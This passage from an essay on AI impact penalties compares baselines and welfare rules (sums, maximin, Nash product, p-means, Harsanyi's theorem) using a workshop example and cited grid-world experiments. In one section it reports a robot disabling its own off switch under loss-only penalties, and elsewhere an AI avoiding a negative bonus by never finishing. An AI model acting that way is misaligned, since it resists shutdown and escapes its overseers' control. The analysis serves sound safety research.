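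Using inaction from the present step as the baseline removes this incentive, because the AI is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change. But the AI's past actions then become part of the baseline, as with the robot that kept the screwdriver. The 2020 paper on future tasks by Krakovna and colleagues gives the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and it gains nothing by closing the door again. With several people, this baseline can treat one person as entitled to what the AI took from another. If the AI takes a bench from B and C starts using it, B's loss counts once, and returning the bench to B later counts as a loss to C.

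Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend inaction from the start. Lindner and colleagues find neither version satisfactory, because they want an AI to undo what it did as a means to its task, such as opening the door, but not the task's results, such as saving the vase. No existing baseline separates the two.

Both inaction baselines also depend on what happens when the AI does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the result may be bad, but argue that the AI didn't cause it. This is reasonable for a robot crossing a room, but less so for an AI that is already driving a car. The car would crash if the AI did nothing, so almost anything else the AI does counts as harmless. Similarly, if nobody can get into the workshop unless an AI unlocks it, everyone's value under inaction is 0, and the AI can give A the room all week without anyone counting as worse off.

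A similar dispute arises in medicine. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), measure harm against a default action. Suppose a disease kills half of all untreated patients, and a treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Compared with no treatment, it harms the 10% of patients whom it kills but who would otherwise have recovered. Beckers and colleagues object that withholding treatment counts as harmless by this measure, so a doctor who only minimised harm would let half the patients die. Richens, Beard and Thompson have the doctor count benefits too, by maximising expected utility minus λ times the expected harm. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, this doctor treats patients as long as λ is below 3.

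The fourth baseline, equal division, doesn't depend on who has what or on what the AI controls. But under it the AI is penalized 0.30 for doing nothing in the workshop, because C is 0.30 short of an equal share. The AI therefore has a reason to rearrange the workshop even if nobody has given it a task. The designer must also decide how many people are sharing, and whether an equal share means equal bench time or an equal chance of finishing a job. A slow worker needs more bench time than a fast one to have the same chance.

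### Counting gains

After choosing a baseline, the designer must decide whether gains count. Write b for a person's value under the baseline and v for their value after the plan. The penalty can count every change, count each person's losses separately, or add up everyone's gains and losses and count only an overall loss:

$$\sum_i |b_i-v_i| \qquad\quad \sum_i \max(b_i-v_i,\,0) \qquad\quad \max\Big(\sum_i (b_i-v_i),\;0\Big)$$

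With inaction as the baseline, these formulas give the following penalties:

| | Every change | Each person's losses | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Plan 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Plan 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Counting every change penalizes the AI for helping people, which seems perverse, but it also discourages the AI from gaining power. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the robot could disable its own off switch. When the baseline was inaction from the start, the robot did so under some penalties that counted only losses, but not under the versions that counted every change. A robot that stays on can reach more states than one that has been switched off, and a penalty on losses doesn't count this gain. For the same reason, such a penalty may not stop an AI from giving A much more power, unless the calculation of B's and C's values accounts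 for how A might use it.

Beckers and colleagues set separate thresholds for harm and benefit. In their example, a child's birthday present may be a disappointment if it costs less than $15 and a treat only if it costs more than $20. A designer could similarly penalise losses below one level and reward gains only above a much higher one.

If the penalty counts only an overall loss, plan 1 is free, although C loses half of what C had. An AI with this penalty can pay for harming C by doing favours for A and B. Counting each person's losses separately prevents this. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do so by rewarding the AI at the end of its task with the expected value of

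$$\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

where s₀ is the starting state and s′ is the final state. This equals V(s₀) minus any loss, so a fall in V reduces the AI's reward but a rise above V(s₀) adds nothing. In one of their examples, several agents want to play with a doll, and the AI has to decide where to leave it. If the AI maximises average value, it moves the doll closer to most of them. With the capped reward it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would set one agent back.

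Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the best policy may still be to cause harm and do just enough good to offset it. This is possible because V is a single number for everything a person can do. For example, the AI can break B's saw and then leave B better chisels that restore B's expected return to its original level. If V represents a group, one member's gain can also offset another's loss.

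The designer can prevent this kind of offsetting by counting the loss of each goal separately, as relative reachability does for states. Krakovna and colleagues criticise empowerment for allowing such offsetting, since it could stay the same if a robot replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase. But counting every lost goal also penalises the AI for swaps that B would welcome.

Help from a third party can also hide a loss. If the AI takes B's saw and A lends B another, B's attainable value returns to its baseline and the AI incurs no penalty. *Counterfactual harm* holds that stealing from someone is harmful even if somebody else later reimburses them. Richens, Beard and Thompson account for this by measuring the direct effect of the thief's action, leaving out what other people do in response.

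Netting does have the advantage of cancelling out luck. Lindner and colleagues point out that in some environments a tiny disturbance changes almost everything that follows. If an AI's delivery van leaves a minute early, a thousand strangers might each gain 0.01 and another thousand might each lose 0.01. Counting only the losses gives a penalty of 10, while netting gives 0. If enough people are affected, an AI penalized for each person's losses might never send the van. The designer can have the AI compare expected values before it acts, when nobody knows who will be lucky. But Lindner and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as AI systems get better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

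### When nobody may lose

A designer can also forbid losses instead of penalising them. In the workshop, every plan makes someone worse off than doing nothing would, so the AI may only do nothing and its task remains undone. If the baseline is 0.50 each, doing nothing also breaks the rule because it leaves C at 0.20, and the AI has no permitted action.

The economist John Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, called an economy optimal if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Once people are making full use of scarce goods, giving one person more means giving another less, so a rule against all losses permits only changes that benefit nobody. Risk makes the rule stricter still. Beckers and colleagues discuss a driverless car with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident on each trip. If even a tiny fall in a passenger's expected value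 counts as a loss, the rule would forbid every trip.

One option is to choose the plan with the smallest total loss. With inaction as the baseline, this is plan 3, as long as one unit of C's value counts for more than half a unit of B's. However, a total doesn't distinguish between taking 0.30 from one person and taking 0.10 from each of three. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty if the average harm to some identifiable group, which may be a single person, is much higher than the average for everyone. If this penalty is large, any policy that avoids such concentrated harm ranks above any policy that doesn't. But if every policy concentrates harm on some group, as happens under severe scarcity, the penalty applies to all of them and the ranking again depends only on total harm.

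Another option is to compensate the losers. Hicks thought that adding up people's satisfactions was like taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. He preferred a test that the economist Nicholas Kaldor had proposed earlier in 1939. Under this test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners but made bread cheaper.

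Suppose the workshop users can transfer chances to one another one for one, perhaps by giving up bench time. Under plan 1, A and B could each give C 0.05, which would return C to 0.20 and leave A at 0.85 and B at 0.55, so plan 1 passes the test. Plans 2 and 3 fail because C gains less than A or B loses. The penalty on overall losses sorts the plans the same way, so a designer who nets gains against losses is in effect using Kaldor and Hicks's test with a fixed exchange rate of one for one. But setting an exchange rate between people requires the comparison that Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid.

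The main objection is that nobody has to pay the compensation. C could have been compensated, but is still at 0.10. Kaldor regarded payment as a political question on which economists had little to say. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, whom some writers credit with inventing the test in 1894, in fact argued that compensation should matter only if somebody pays it.

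The test can also contradict itself. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass if the change yields more of one good and less of another. An AI that followed the test could rearrange the workshop on Monday, put everything back on Tuesday, and count both moves as improvements. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes and its reversal fails.

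An AI may be able to arrange the compensation itself. If plan 1 includes the transfers to C, nobody ends up below their value under inaction, so a penalty on each person's losses is zero. This gives the AI a reason to look for such transfers. They work only if C can use what A and B have to offer. For example, bench time doesn't compensate C if C needed a tool that no longer exists.

Another option is to guarantee everyone a minimum and allow losses above it. In the workshop, a minimum of 0.20 rules out plan 1, a minimum of 0.40 leaves only plan 2, and a minimum of 0.50 rules out every plan. The designer therefore has to know what is achievable before setting the minimum.

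Beckers and colleagues build this limit into their definition of harm. If d is the default level, u is what a person gets and u′ is what they would have got from an alternative action, the harm relative to that alternative is

$$\max\big(0,\;\min(d,u')-u\big)$$

Their example is a waiter who can expect a 20% tip on a $100 bill from a diner who has only $5. Tipping $5 does not harm the waiter, because no more was available, but tipping $1 does. In the workshop, C can have at most 0.40 under any plan, so with a default of 0.50, plan 2 harms nobody. However, the definition applies this limit to one person at a time. If A and B both need the only key, either could have had it, so whoever doesn't get it counts as harmed.

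### Protecting what people already hold

The main objection to inaction baselines is that they give the most protection to people who already have the most. In the workshop, the baseline protects all of A's 0.80, so Plan 2 gets the heaviest penalty, even though it doubles C's chances and leaves nobody below 0.40. Hicks noted a similar limit in a footnote. From any given starting point, changes that harm nobody can lead to only some of the optimal arrangements, because the others would leave some people worse off than they were at the start. A society with a different starting point could have reached those others.

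These baselines also reward people for taking things early. Suppose A and B share a bench, and each has a value of 0.50. The week before an AI arrives, A bolts a private machine to the bench, which raises A's value to 0.90 and lowers B's to 0.10. If the penalty counts only losses, any plan that restores sharing is now penalized 0.40 for A's loss, and B's gain does not offset it. If both know the AI is coming, each has a reason to take over the bench first. Both inaction baselines also protect seizures made after the AI arrives, since people would have made them without it. A starting-state baseline protects only what people took beforehand, but it makes the AI responsible for preventing later seizures, along with ordinary uses of the bench.

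One reply is that the baseline is meant to separate what the AI causes from what it doesn't, not to be fair. Krakovna and colleagues use it to represent what happens by default. People who want to restore sharing can make that the AI's task and set a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty. But this helps B only if B has a say in the AI's tasks, and the person who has taken over the bench may also be giving the AI its instructions.

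A stronger reply is that some holdings deserve protection even when taking them would do more good. Beckers and colleagues use the standard case of Billy, a healthy man whose organs could save five hospital patients if he were killed. If the baseline is everyone's current state of health, killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. Few people would want an AI that ignored this distinction. But the case does little to justify A's claim to the bench, because A got the bench by reaching it first, and Billy's claim to his organs has no such basis.

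Philosophers have long argued about when taking something first creates a right to it. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that people come to own unowned things by working on them, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they acquired fairly or received from someone who was entitled to it, and that past injustices should be corrected. On this view, A's 0.90 deserves no protection if A wronged B by taking over the bench, and the designer should set the baseline to the time before A did so. The AI would then need a reliable record of how everyone got what they have, because the present state of the workshop doesn't show this.

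Nozick also needed a baseline. He allowed people to take unowned things if this left others no worse off than if the things had stayed free for everyone to use. Suppose A takes over an unowned bench that A and B had both used, organises the work better, and lets B use it on terms that keep B at 0.50. B is no worse off, so A meets Nozick's condition. G. A. Cohen objected that this comparison leaves out other possibilities. B might have taken the bench and organised it equally well, or the two might have owned it jointly and had to agree on terms. B may be much worse off than in either of those cases. A designer who appeals to fair acquisition therefore still has to choose a baseline.

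Equal division removes the reward for getting there first, and it has philosophical support. Steiner, for example, argues that everyone has a right to an equal share of natural resources. But A's ability in the workshop may come from years of practice, or from tools A made, and Steiner's argument doesn't give B and C a share of those.

A designer could also combine the two baselines by protecting what each person has under inaction, but only up to an equal share. In the workshop, the protected levels are then 0.50 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.20 for C. The penalty is 0.10 for plan 1, zero for plan 2 and 0.05 for plan 3. Doing nothing also has no penalty, so the AI has no reason to redistribute anything uninvited. A's protected level stays at 0.50 even if A takes over the bench. However, the AI could reduce A's value from 0.80 to 0.50 merely because this was slightly more convenient. Penalizing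 losses above the equal share at a lower rate, instead of not at all, would discourage this, but the designer would then have to decide how much less a loss matters when the person who bears it has more.

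## Weighted sums, worst-off rules and products

Once the designer has a scale and a baseline, the AI still has to combine A's, B's and C's numbers into one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a comparison of game theory with reinforcement learning, notes that maximising the total and maximising the lowest value are the same thing when there is only one protected agent. The two also coincide when all agents share one reward, but they can lead to different outcomes when interests diverge. In the workshop, plan 1 has the highest sum, while plan 2 has the highest minimum and the highest product.

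### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each person's attainable value by a weight and adds the results:

$$W=\sum_i w_i V_i$$

With equal weights, a gain of 0.10 counts the same whoever receives it. The sum is also easy to use in a learning system, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Unless the penalty counts only losses, the baseline doesn't affect how the plans rank, because subtracting a fixed baseline from each person's value lowers every plan's total by the same amount.

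The sum ignores how gains and losses are spread across agents. In Klassen and McIlraith's *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, for example, the oil-leaking truck can clean only three squares. One choice of squares lets the beaver reach both the tree and the wood but cuts the raccoon off from the fountain. Another lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain. Both choices save two of the three goals, so a count of saved goals ranks them equally.

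Raising C's weight moves the choice from plan 1 directly to plan 2, as with the exchange rates earlier. No increase puts plan 3 first, although it is the natural compromise between the other two. A designer who wants the compromise has to take weight away from B or use a different kind of rule.

### The worst-off rule

The worst-off rule, also called maximin, scores a plan by its lowest value:

$$W=\min_i V_i$$

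Writers on AI often call the worst-off rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in 1971 that social institutions should be arranged to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The rule protects C from plan 1, which benefits A and B at C's expense. But it also allows large losses to the others for a small gain to C. If C has 0.40 and A and B both have 0.90, under the rule the AI would cut A and B to 0.41 to raise C to 0.41.

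The rule also stops working when the AI can't help the worst-off person. Suppose a fourth workshop user, D, has a 0.05 chance of finishing a job whatever the AI does. Every plan now scores 0.05, so the AI has no reason to avoid halving C's chances. The lexical refinement, leximin, compares the lowest values first, then the second-lowest if those tie, and so on. D's values tie, so C's decide the result, and plan 2 wins again. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) presents leximin as a way to relax maximin's strictness. Leximin is still strict, since a tiny gain for the worst off outweighs any loss to people above them. It also only ranks plans, so it gives the designer no amount to subtract from the AI's task reward.

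In an impact penalty, the designer can apply the worst-off rule to what people have or to what they lose. A designer who minimises the largest loss relative to inaction chooses plan 3 instead of plan 2. This mostly protects A, who has the most to lose, whereas applying the rule to what people have protects C, who has the least.

### The product

The Nash product multiplies the values together:

$$W=\prod_i V_i$$

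Under this rule, opposite changes by the same factor cancel out, so doubling C's chances makes up for halving A's. Plan 2 doubles C's chances and multiplies A's by 0.625, so the product rises by a quarter. Plan 1 halves C's chances, and the gains of 12.5% and 20% to A and B don't make up for it. Like the sum, the product ranks the plans the same way whatever fixed baseline the designer divides by. The ranking also stays the same if one person's unit changes, which is why designers who distrust their scales like the product. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) strongly favours rules that are also unaffected by adding a constant, and gets them by treating people's rankings of policies as votes.

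The product comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, which multiplies people's gains over what each would have without an agreement. That baseline doesn't transfer well to the workshop, because every plan leaves somebody below their value under inaction, so the three would never all agree to one. Multiplying the values themselves amounts to assuming that everyone would have no abilities without an agreement.

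Values near zero have a large effect on the product. The AI would cut A's value from 0.80 to 0.40 to raise someone else's from 0.01 to slightly more than 0.02. If anyone's value is exactly 0 under every plan, all the products are 0 and the rule can't rank the plans. Negative values cause worse problems, as one of the experiments below shows.

### One parameter between them

All three rules belong to one family. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) applies it to reinforcement learning under the name of the generalised p-mean:

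$$M_p=\Big(\frac1N\sum_i V_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

N is the number of people, all values must be positive, and p is at most 1. At p = 1, the formula gives the average, which ranks plans the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which ranks plans the same way as the product. As p goes to negative infinity, the formula approaches the lowest value.

The parameter p controls inequality aversion. In the workshop under inaction, A has four times C's chances, and a small gain to C counts for 4^(1−p) times as much as the same gain to A. That is 1 at p = 1, 2 at p = 0.5, 4 at p = 0 and 16 at p = −1. The plans then score as follows:

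| p | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.497 | Plan 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.465 | 0.469 | Plan 3 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.378 | 0.464 | 0.442 | Plan 2 |
| −1 | 0.235 | 0.462 | 0.393 | Plan 2 |
| −∞ (lowest value) | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.240 | Plan 2 |

Scores fall as p falls, except for a plan that gives everyone the same amount. Plan 2 is nearly equal, so its score falls only a little, while plan 1 drops from first place to last. Plan 3 comes first only when p is between about 0.43 and 0.57. Each plan is therefore best for some value of p, and the designer could not determine the right value through any experiment on the workshop.

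*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* addresses this with a small portfolio of policies that includes a nearly best one for every p. In the workshop, plans 1 and 2 would be enough, since for every p one of them scores within 2% of the best. People can then debate two concrete plans instead of an exponent, though they still have to choose between them.

Another family gives weights to positions instead of people. The generalised Gini function sorts the values from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

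$$W=\sum_k w_k V_{(k)},\qquad V_{(1)}\le V_{(2)}\le\dots,\quad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots$$

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Gini function because it meets three conditions. The score rises when anyone gains, stays the same when two people swap values, and rises when value moves from someone better off to someone worse off. A plain sum fails the third condition. Equal weights on every rank give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest rank gives the worst-off rule. Unlike most p-means, the Gini function doesn't need a meaningful zero, because adding the same constant to everyone's value doesn't change the order of the plans.

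The two families can disagree even when both lie between the average and the minimum. One Gini function mixes the average and the lowest value, with a share t on the lowest. As t rises past about 0.18, the best plan switches from plan 1 to plan 2, and plan 3 is never the best. Choosing to be moderately averse to inequality therefore doesn't determine which plan the AI should follow.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* also describes a less reliable approach, which subtracts a multiple λ of the spread of the values from their sum. If the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest values and λ is 2, raising A from 0.80 to 0.90 without lowering anyone else's value adds 0.10 to the sum and 0.20 to the deduction. The AI would then have a reason to stop A from gaining.

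### Considerate reinforcement learning

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built several of these rules into a learning system. In the version that distinguishes between agents, the acting AI receives its own reward r₁ at every step, multiplied by α₁. When it finishes in a state s′, it also receives

$$\gamma\sum_i \alpha_i\,\bar V_i(s'),\qquad \bar V_i(s')=\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

V̄_i is agent i's expected return from s′, averaged over agent i's possible value functions, and α_i is the caring coefficient for agent i. The AI ignores the other agents if their coefficients are all 0, and it ignores the reward for its own task if α₁ is 0.

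The worst-off version replaces the sum with the lowest α_i V̄_i. A separate worst-case version takes the lowest value among all value functions that have any chance of being correct. The two versions differ when the AI is unsure what someone wants. Suppose D's return is equally likely to be 10 or 2, and E's is 5. D's average is 6, so the worst-off version uses E's 5, while the worst-case version uses D's 2.

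Under a rule that takes the minimum of the agents' weighted returns, raising an agent's caring coefficient can make the AI care about that agent less or more, depending on the sign of the returns. If A's return is 20 and B's is 30, A is the worst off, but doubling A's coefficient raises A's figure to 40, so the AI focuses on B instead. If the returns are −20 and −30, B is the worst off, but doubling A's coefficient lowers A's figure to −40, so the AI focuses on A instead. In most of these experiments, each step gives a reward of −1, so returns are negative.

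The experiments use small grid worlds. In the version published in 2022, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared three AIs in a shared kitchen. One considered only its task, one also considered its own future abilities, and one considered the next cook's. In one test, cooking with peanuts contaminated the kitchen, and the next cook was allergic to them. The first AI left the mess. The second took one step to clean, which was enough for its own future use but not for the next cook's. The third took two steps to disinfect the kitchen, and the next cook lost nothing. In another test, the AI took a step to turn on an oven it didn't need, which saved the next cook two steps.

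In the doll example, where averaging favoured the majority, the worst-case rule led the AI to leave the doll where the furthest agent had the shortest possible walk. An AI that considered only its own future left the doll by its own door. Each value function here belonged to one agent, so the worst-case rule was also a worst-off rule.

#### How much to care

Three agents in the garden experiment want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 per step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. The acting AI gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1. If agent 2's coefficient is 0, the AI walks through the garden, and if it is 1, the AI walks around it. At 10, the AI accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the longer path.

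If agent 3 would otherwise have crossed the garden once, the fence saves agent 2 a loss of 20. At a coefficient of 10 the AI counts this as 200, which is far more than the 50 and agent 3's extra steps combined. Without the weight, the fence leaves the three agents more than 30 worse off in total. The AI starts to favor the fence at a coefficient of a little over 2.5. The designer can't tell from the formula that some of the losses caused by a large weight on one agent will fall on another.

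In the shared-key experiment, the AI and a second agent both need the factory's only key, and both act at the same time. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues varied the second agent's coefficient:

| Coefficient for the second agent | AI's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

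In the first row, the AI leaves with the key. If it returned the key, it would lose 1 and the second agent would gain 90, so it does this once the coefficient exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When the coefficient exceeds 1, the AI also lets the second agent use the key first. The AI then loses 8 and the second agent gains 8, so their total stays the same.

The first change hardly depends on the rule. A sum, a worst-off rule or almost any coefficient above zero leads the AI to return the key, because the gain is much larger than the loss. The second change depends only on the coefficient. Any rule that treats both agents alike ranks the last two rows equally, since they contain the same two numbers. A product wrongly scores the selfish outcome highest, because multiplying −24 by −123 gives 2,952, while multiplying −25 by −33 gives only 825.

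When the agents used the factory one after the other, larger coefficients led the AI to carry extra materials for the second agent, which reduced the AI's own reward by 12. The second agent gained less than the AI lost, so their average reward fell. This is the expected result of maximizing a sum that gives the second agent a weight above 1. The middle range of coefficients gave the highest total reward.

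#### The last person to reach

In the mail-room experiment, five other agents, A to E, may later need a key. The AI can leave it in Room 1, which only C and D can enter, in Room 2, which everyone but E can enter, or in a distant common area. The AI's bonus is the share of agents who can get the key, multiplied by a coefficient. The AI chose Room 1 when the coefficient was 1, Room 2 when it was 5 and the common area when it was 25. Giving E access adds 0.2 to the share, which is worth one extra step at a coefficient of 5 and five extra steps at 25. With this averaged bonus, the AI therefore leaves E out until the coefficient is large, because giving E access takes more steps.

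The worst-off rule would do better for E but could do worse for A and B. Both rooms leave E with no access, so both score 0. If the common area is too far away, the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer Room 2, and the AI saves steps by using Room 1, which also locks out A and B.

The method also gives some AIs a reason never to finish, because the bonus arrives only at the end and they can avoid a negative bonus by carrying on forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes if every step carries a penalty, the AI doesn't discount the future and finishing is always possible.

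### Protecting goals and plans

The planning method of Klassen and colleagues needs no reward functions for the other agents. The designer lists pairs of a goal G and an agent i who could reach it at the start, gives each pair a weight, and scores the AI's plan by adding the weights of the pairs it breaks:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{(G,i)} w(G,i)\cdot\mathbf 1[\,i\text{ can no longer reach }G\,]$$

A lower score is better. The truck's direct route scores 3 and the route with cleaning scores 1. Klassen and colleagues suggest two meanings for the weights. If a weight is the probability that i will act next and want G, the best plan has the lowest chance of blocking the next agent. If it measures how important the goal is, the AI can protect people's freedom to choose unexpected goals.

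To find such a plan, the method builds a larger planning problem and gives it to a standard planner. Once the AI has reached its own goal, the planner copies the resulting state. It then tries to reach each listed goal using only the actions of that goal's agent, and restores the copied state after each attempt. It adds the weight of each goal it does not reach to a total. The solution with the lowest total therefore begins with the plan that puts the smallest weight of goals out of reach.

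A second score counts how many of the other agents' existing plans a route breaks. The cleaning route breaks two plans but blocks only one goal, because the raccoon can still reach the fountain, though not by its usual path. Protecting plans saves other agents the effort of finding new ones.

Klassen and colleagues tested the method on 12 planning problems with all weights set to 1. Ordinary planning blocked at least one goal in five of them. The goal-protecting method blocked none, except in the truck problem, where it reduced the number from three to one. It was much slower, taking 38 seconds instead of half a second on the truck problem. Another method minimised the number of facts about the world that the plan changed, but this didn't always protect goals. In one floor-painting problem, it cut the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

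The score is a weighted sum, and it gives the truck's two cleaning schemes the same value. If the designer instead measured the share of each animal's goals that survives, the scheme that saves both of the beaver's goals would give the beaver 1 and the other animal 0. The second scheme would give the beaver 0.5 and the other animal 1. The sum, the minimum and the product of these shares are all higher for the second scheme.

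### Averaging before or after applying the rule

When chance is involved, the result of a worst-off rule can depend on whether the AI averages over outcomes before or after taking the lowest value. The workshop table doesn't show this problem. Suppose an AI has one key that two people want, and it can either give the key to A or toss a coin. One person ends up with 1 and the other with 0 either way, so if the AI takes the lowest value in each outcome and then averages, both options score 0. If it averages each person's value first, the coin toss gives each person 0.5, so the lowest value is 0.5. The sum is 1 for both options, in either order.

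*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fair system must average over outcomes before applying the rule. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* ties the choice to how the policy will be used, with averaging first suited to a policy that will run many times and applying the rule to each outcome suited to one whose single run matters. If the AI tosses the coin every morning, both people get the room about half the time, but if it tosses only once, the loser gets nothing, and having had a fair chance may not make up for that.

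The worst-off reward of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues combines the two approaches. For each state in which the AI might finish, it averages over what each agent might want, then takes the minimum across agents. An AI with this reward has no reason to toss the coin.

When the AI allocates something repeatedly, it also needs to account for past allocations. If A had the room yesterday, a rule based only on today would treat A and B as equals. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) has the system count past allocations, with less weight on older ones. People take turns in a similar way, since few would expect compensation for missing the room three years ago.

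Much of this recent work concerns returns, which measure what agents actually get. For example, *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers the minimum, the Gini function and the Nash product as measures of fairness between agents' expected returns. A rule that is fair when applied to returns may not be fair when applied to abilities, because two agents can both be able to use a key that only one of them will get.

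### Whether the arguments carry over to abilities

Rawls's argument for the worst-off rule applies to power better than its use in machine learning suggests. He was concerned with how primary goods such as rights, liberties and the social bases of self-respect are distributed, and these are closer to abilities than to satisfaction. But he meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and it's much less plausible as a rule for each decision about a workshop.

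The best-known argument for sums is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that AI researchers often appeal to it when they argue that an AI serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. A prospect is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* and Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, state the premises in slightly different forms, which come to this:

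1. Each person's ranking of prospects follows expected utility theory. Among other things, this requires independence: if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we mix both with the same chance of a third.
2. The ranking of a moral observer, here the designer, follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall.

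The conclusion is that the observer's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant:

$$W=\sum_i w_i u_i + c$$

The third premise requires the observer to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, so the observer's utility can depend only on the individual utilities. The first two premises imply that each person's utility for a coin toss between x and y is halfway between their utilities for x and y, and that the same is true of the observer. Other probabilities give the corresponding weighted averages. The function from individual utilities to the observer's utility must therefore preserve these averages, which makes it a weighted sum plus a constant. The theorem doesn't show that the weights are equal, which would require a further premise and a common scale for the individual utilities.

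*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) compares Harsanyi's result with theorems based on the economist Gérard Debreu's axioms. Those theorems allow an extra increasing function in the formula, which leaves room for inequality aversion. Harsanyi's premises about prospects require that function to be a straight line, so anyone who favours a product or a worst-off rule has to reject one of those premises.

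Many people reject the second because of cases like the key. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair observer would rather toss a coin than give the key to A outright, although a sum with equal weights ranks the two options equally. Mongin notes that Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. They argued that the numbers in expected utility theory predict choices between gambles and needn't measure how well off anyone is, so a weighted sum of them may not be a sum of welfare.

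If u is replaced by attainable value, the first premise also becomes doubtful. Suppose the AI will put a key behind one of two doors, and A has time to open only one. If A knows where the key is, A's attainable value is 1, whichever door it is. If a coin flip decides the door and A isn't told the result, A's attainable value is 0.5. Independence implies that a mixture of two equally good prospects is as good as either, but here the mixture is only half as good. The premise holds if people always learn what has happened before they have to act.

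The third premise is persuasive for preferences, because an AI that violated it would be overriding everyone. That reason doesn't apply to measured abilities, which people may not want increased. For example, an AI that replaces a care home's piano with thirty tools may give every resident more options but please none of them. The premise would also favour lying to the two early risers in the key game, since the lie raises each one's POWER.

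Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that people agree about probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) drops this assumption. Suppose A is 90% sure the next delivery will be wood, B is 90% sure it will be metal, and each wants the AI's help for the day. If the AI promises to help A if wood arrives and B if metal does, each expects to get help with probability 0.9. An AI with its own fixed beliefs and fixed weights has no reason to make this promise. The paper shows that the best AI for both people gradually shifts its priorities towards the one whose predictions come true. This is less of a problem for an impact penalty, since the AI calculates everyone's attainable value from its own model, though the people it protects may disagree with that model.

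Weighted sums can also produce inconsistent plans when agents discount future rewards at different rates. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. Rewards five steps away then count for 0.59 and 0.03 of their immediate value, so an AI that starts with equal weights plans to serve A almost exclusively at that point. If it recalculates when it gets there, A and B count equally again and it abandons its plan. *Consistent Aggregation* concludes that a consistent AI would need rewards that depend on what happened earlier, not just on the present state.

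This removes the argument that rationality requires summing abilities, though it doesn't show that summing them is wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that even someone who accepts a sum of utilities as the ideal may often do better in practice with other rules.

### Ranking distributions of options

Some economists have studied abilities directly, asking when one distribution of opportunity sets is more equal than another. For incomes, the standard answer is that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, as long as it doesn't reverse who is richer. A classical theorem shows that one distribution can be reached from another by such transfers if and only if every inequality-averse welfare function ranks the first at least as high as the second. A designer who can reach a new distribution this way doesn't need to choose a value of p.

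Ok and Kranich (1998), in *The measurement of opportunity inequality*, prove a similar theorem for two people whose sets are ranked by the number of options. The result depends on what counts as a transfer. In an example from the 1995 working paper, one person has option a and another has b and c. An equalising transfer gives b to the first person without taking it from the second.

This suits options that many people can have at once, such as permission to use a library, but not exclusive ones, such as the use of a workshop bench. Suppose the first person has only option a, and the second has a, b and c. Taking a from the second person and giving the first person b leaves them with two options each. This would be more equal if options were counted like incomes, but Ok and Kranich's ordering doesn't rank the two distributions, because someone has lost an option. The theorem therefore gives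 no guidance when the AI must take options from one person to help another.

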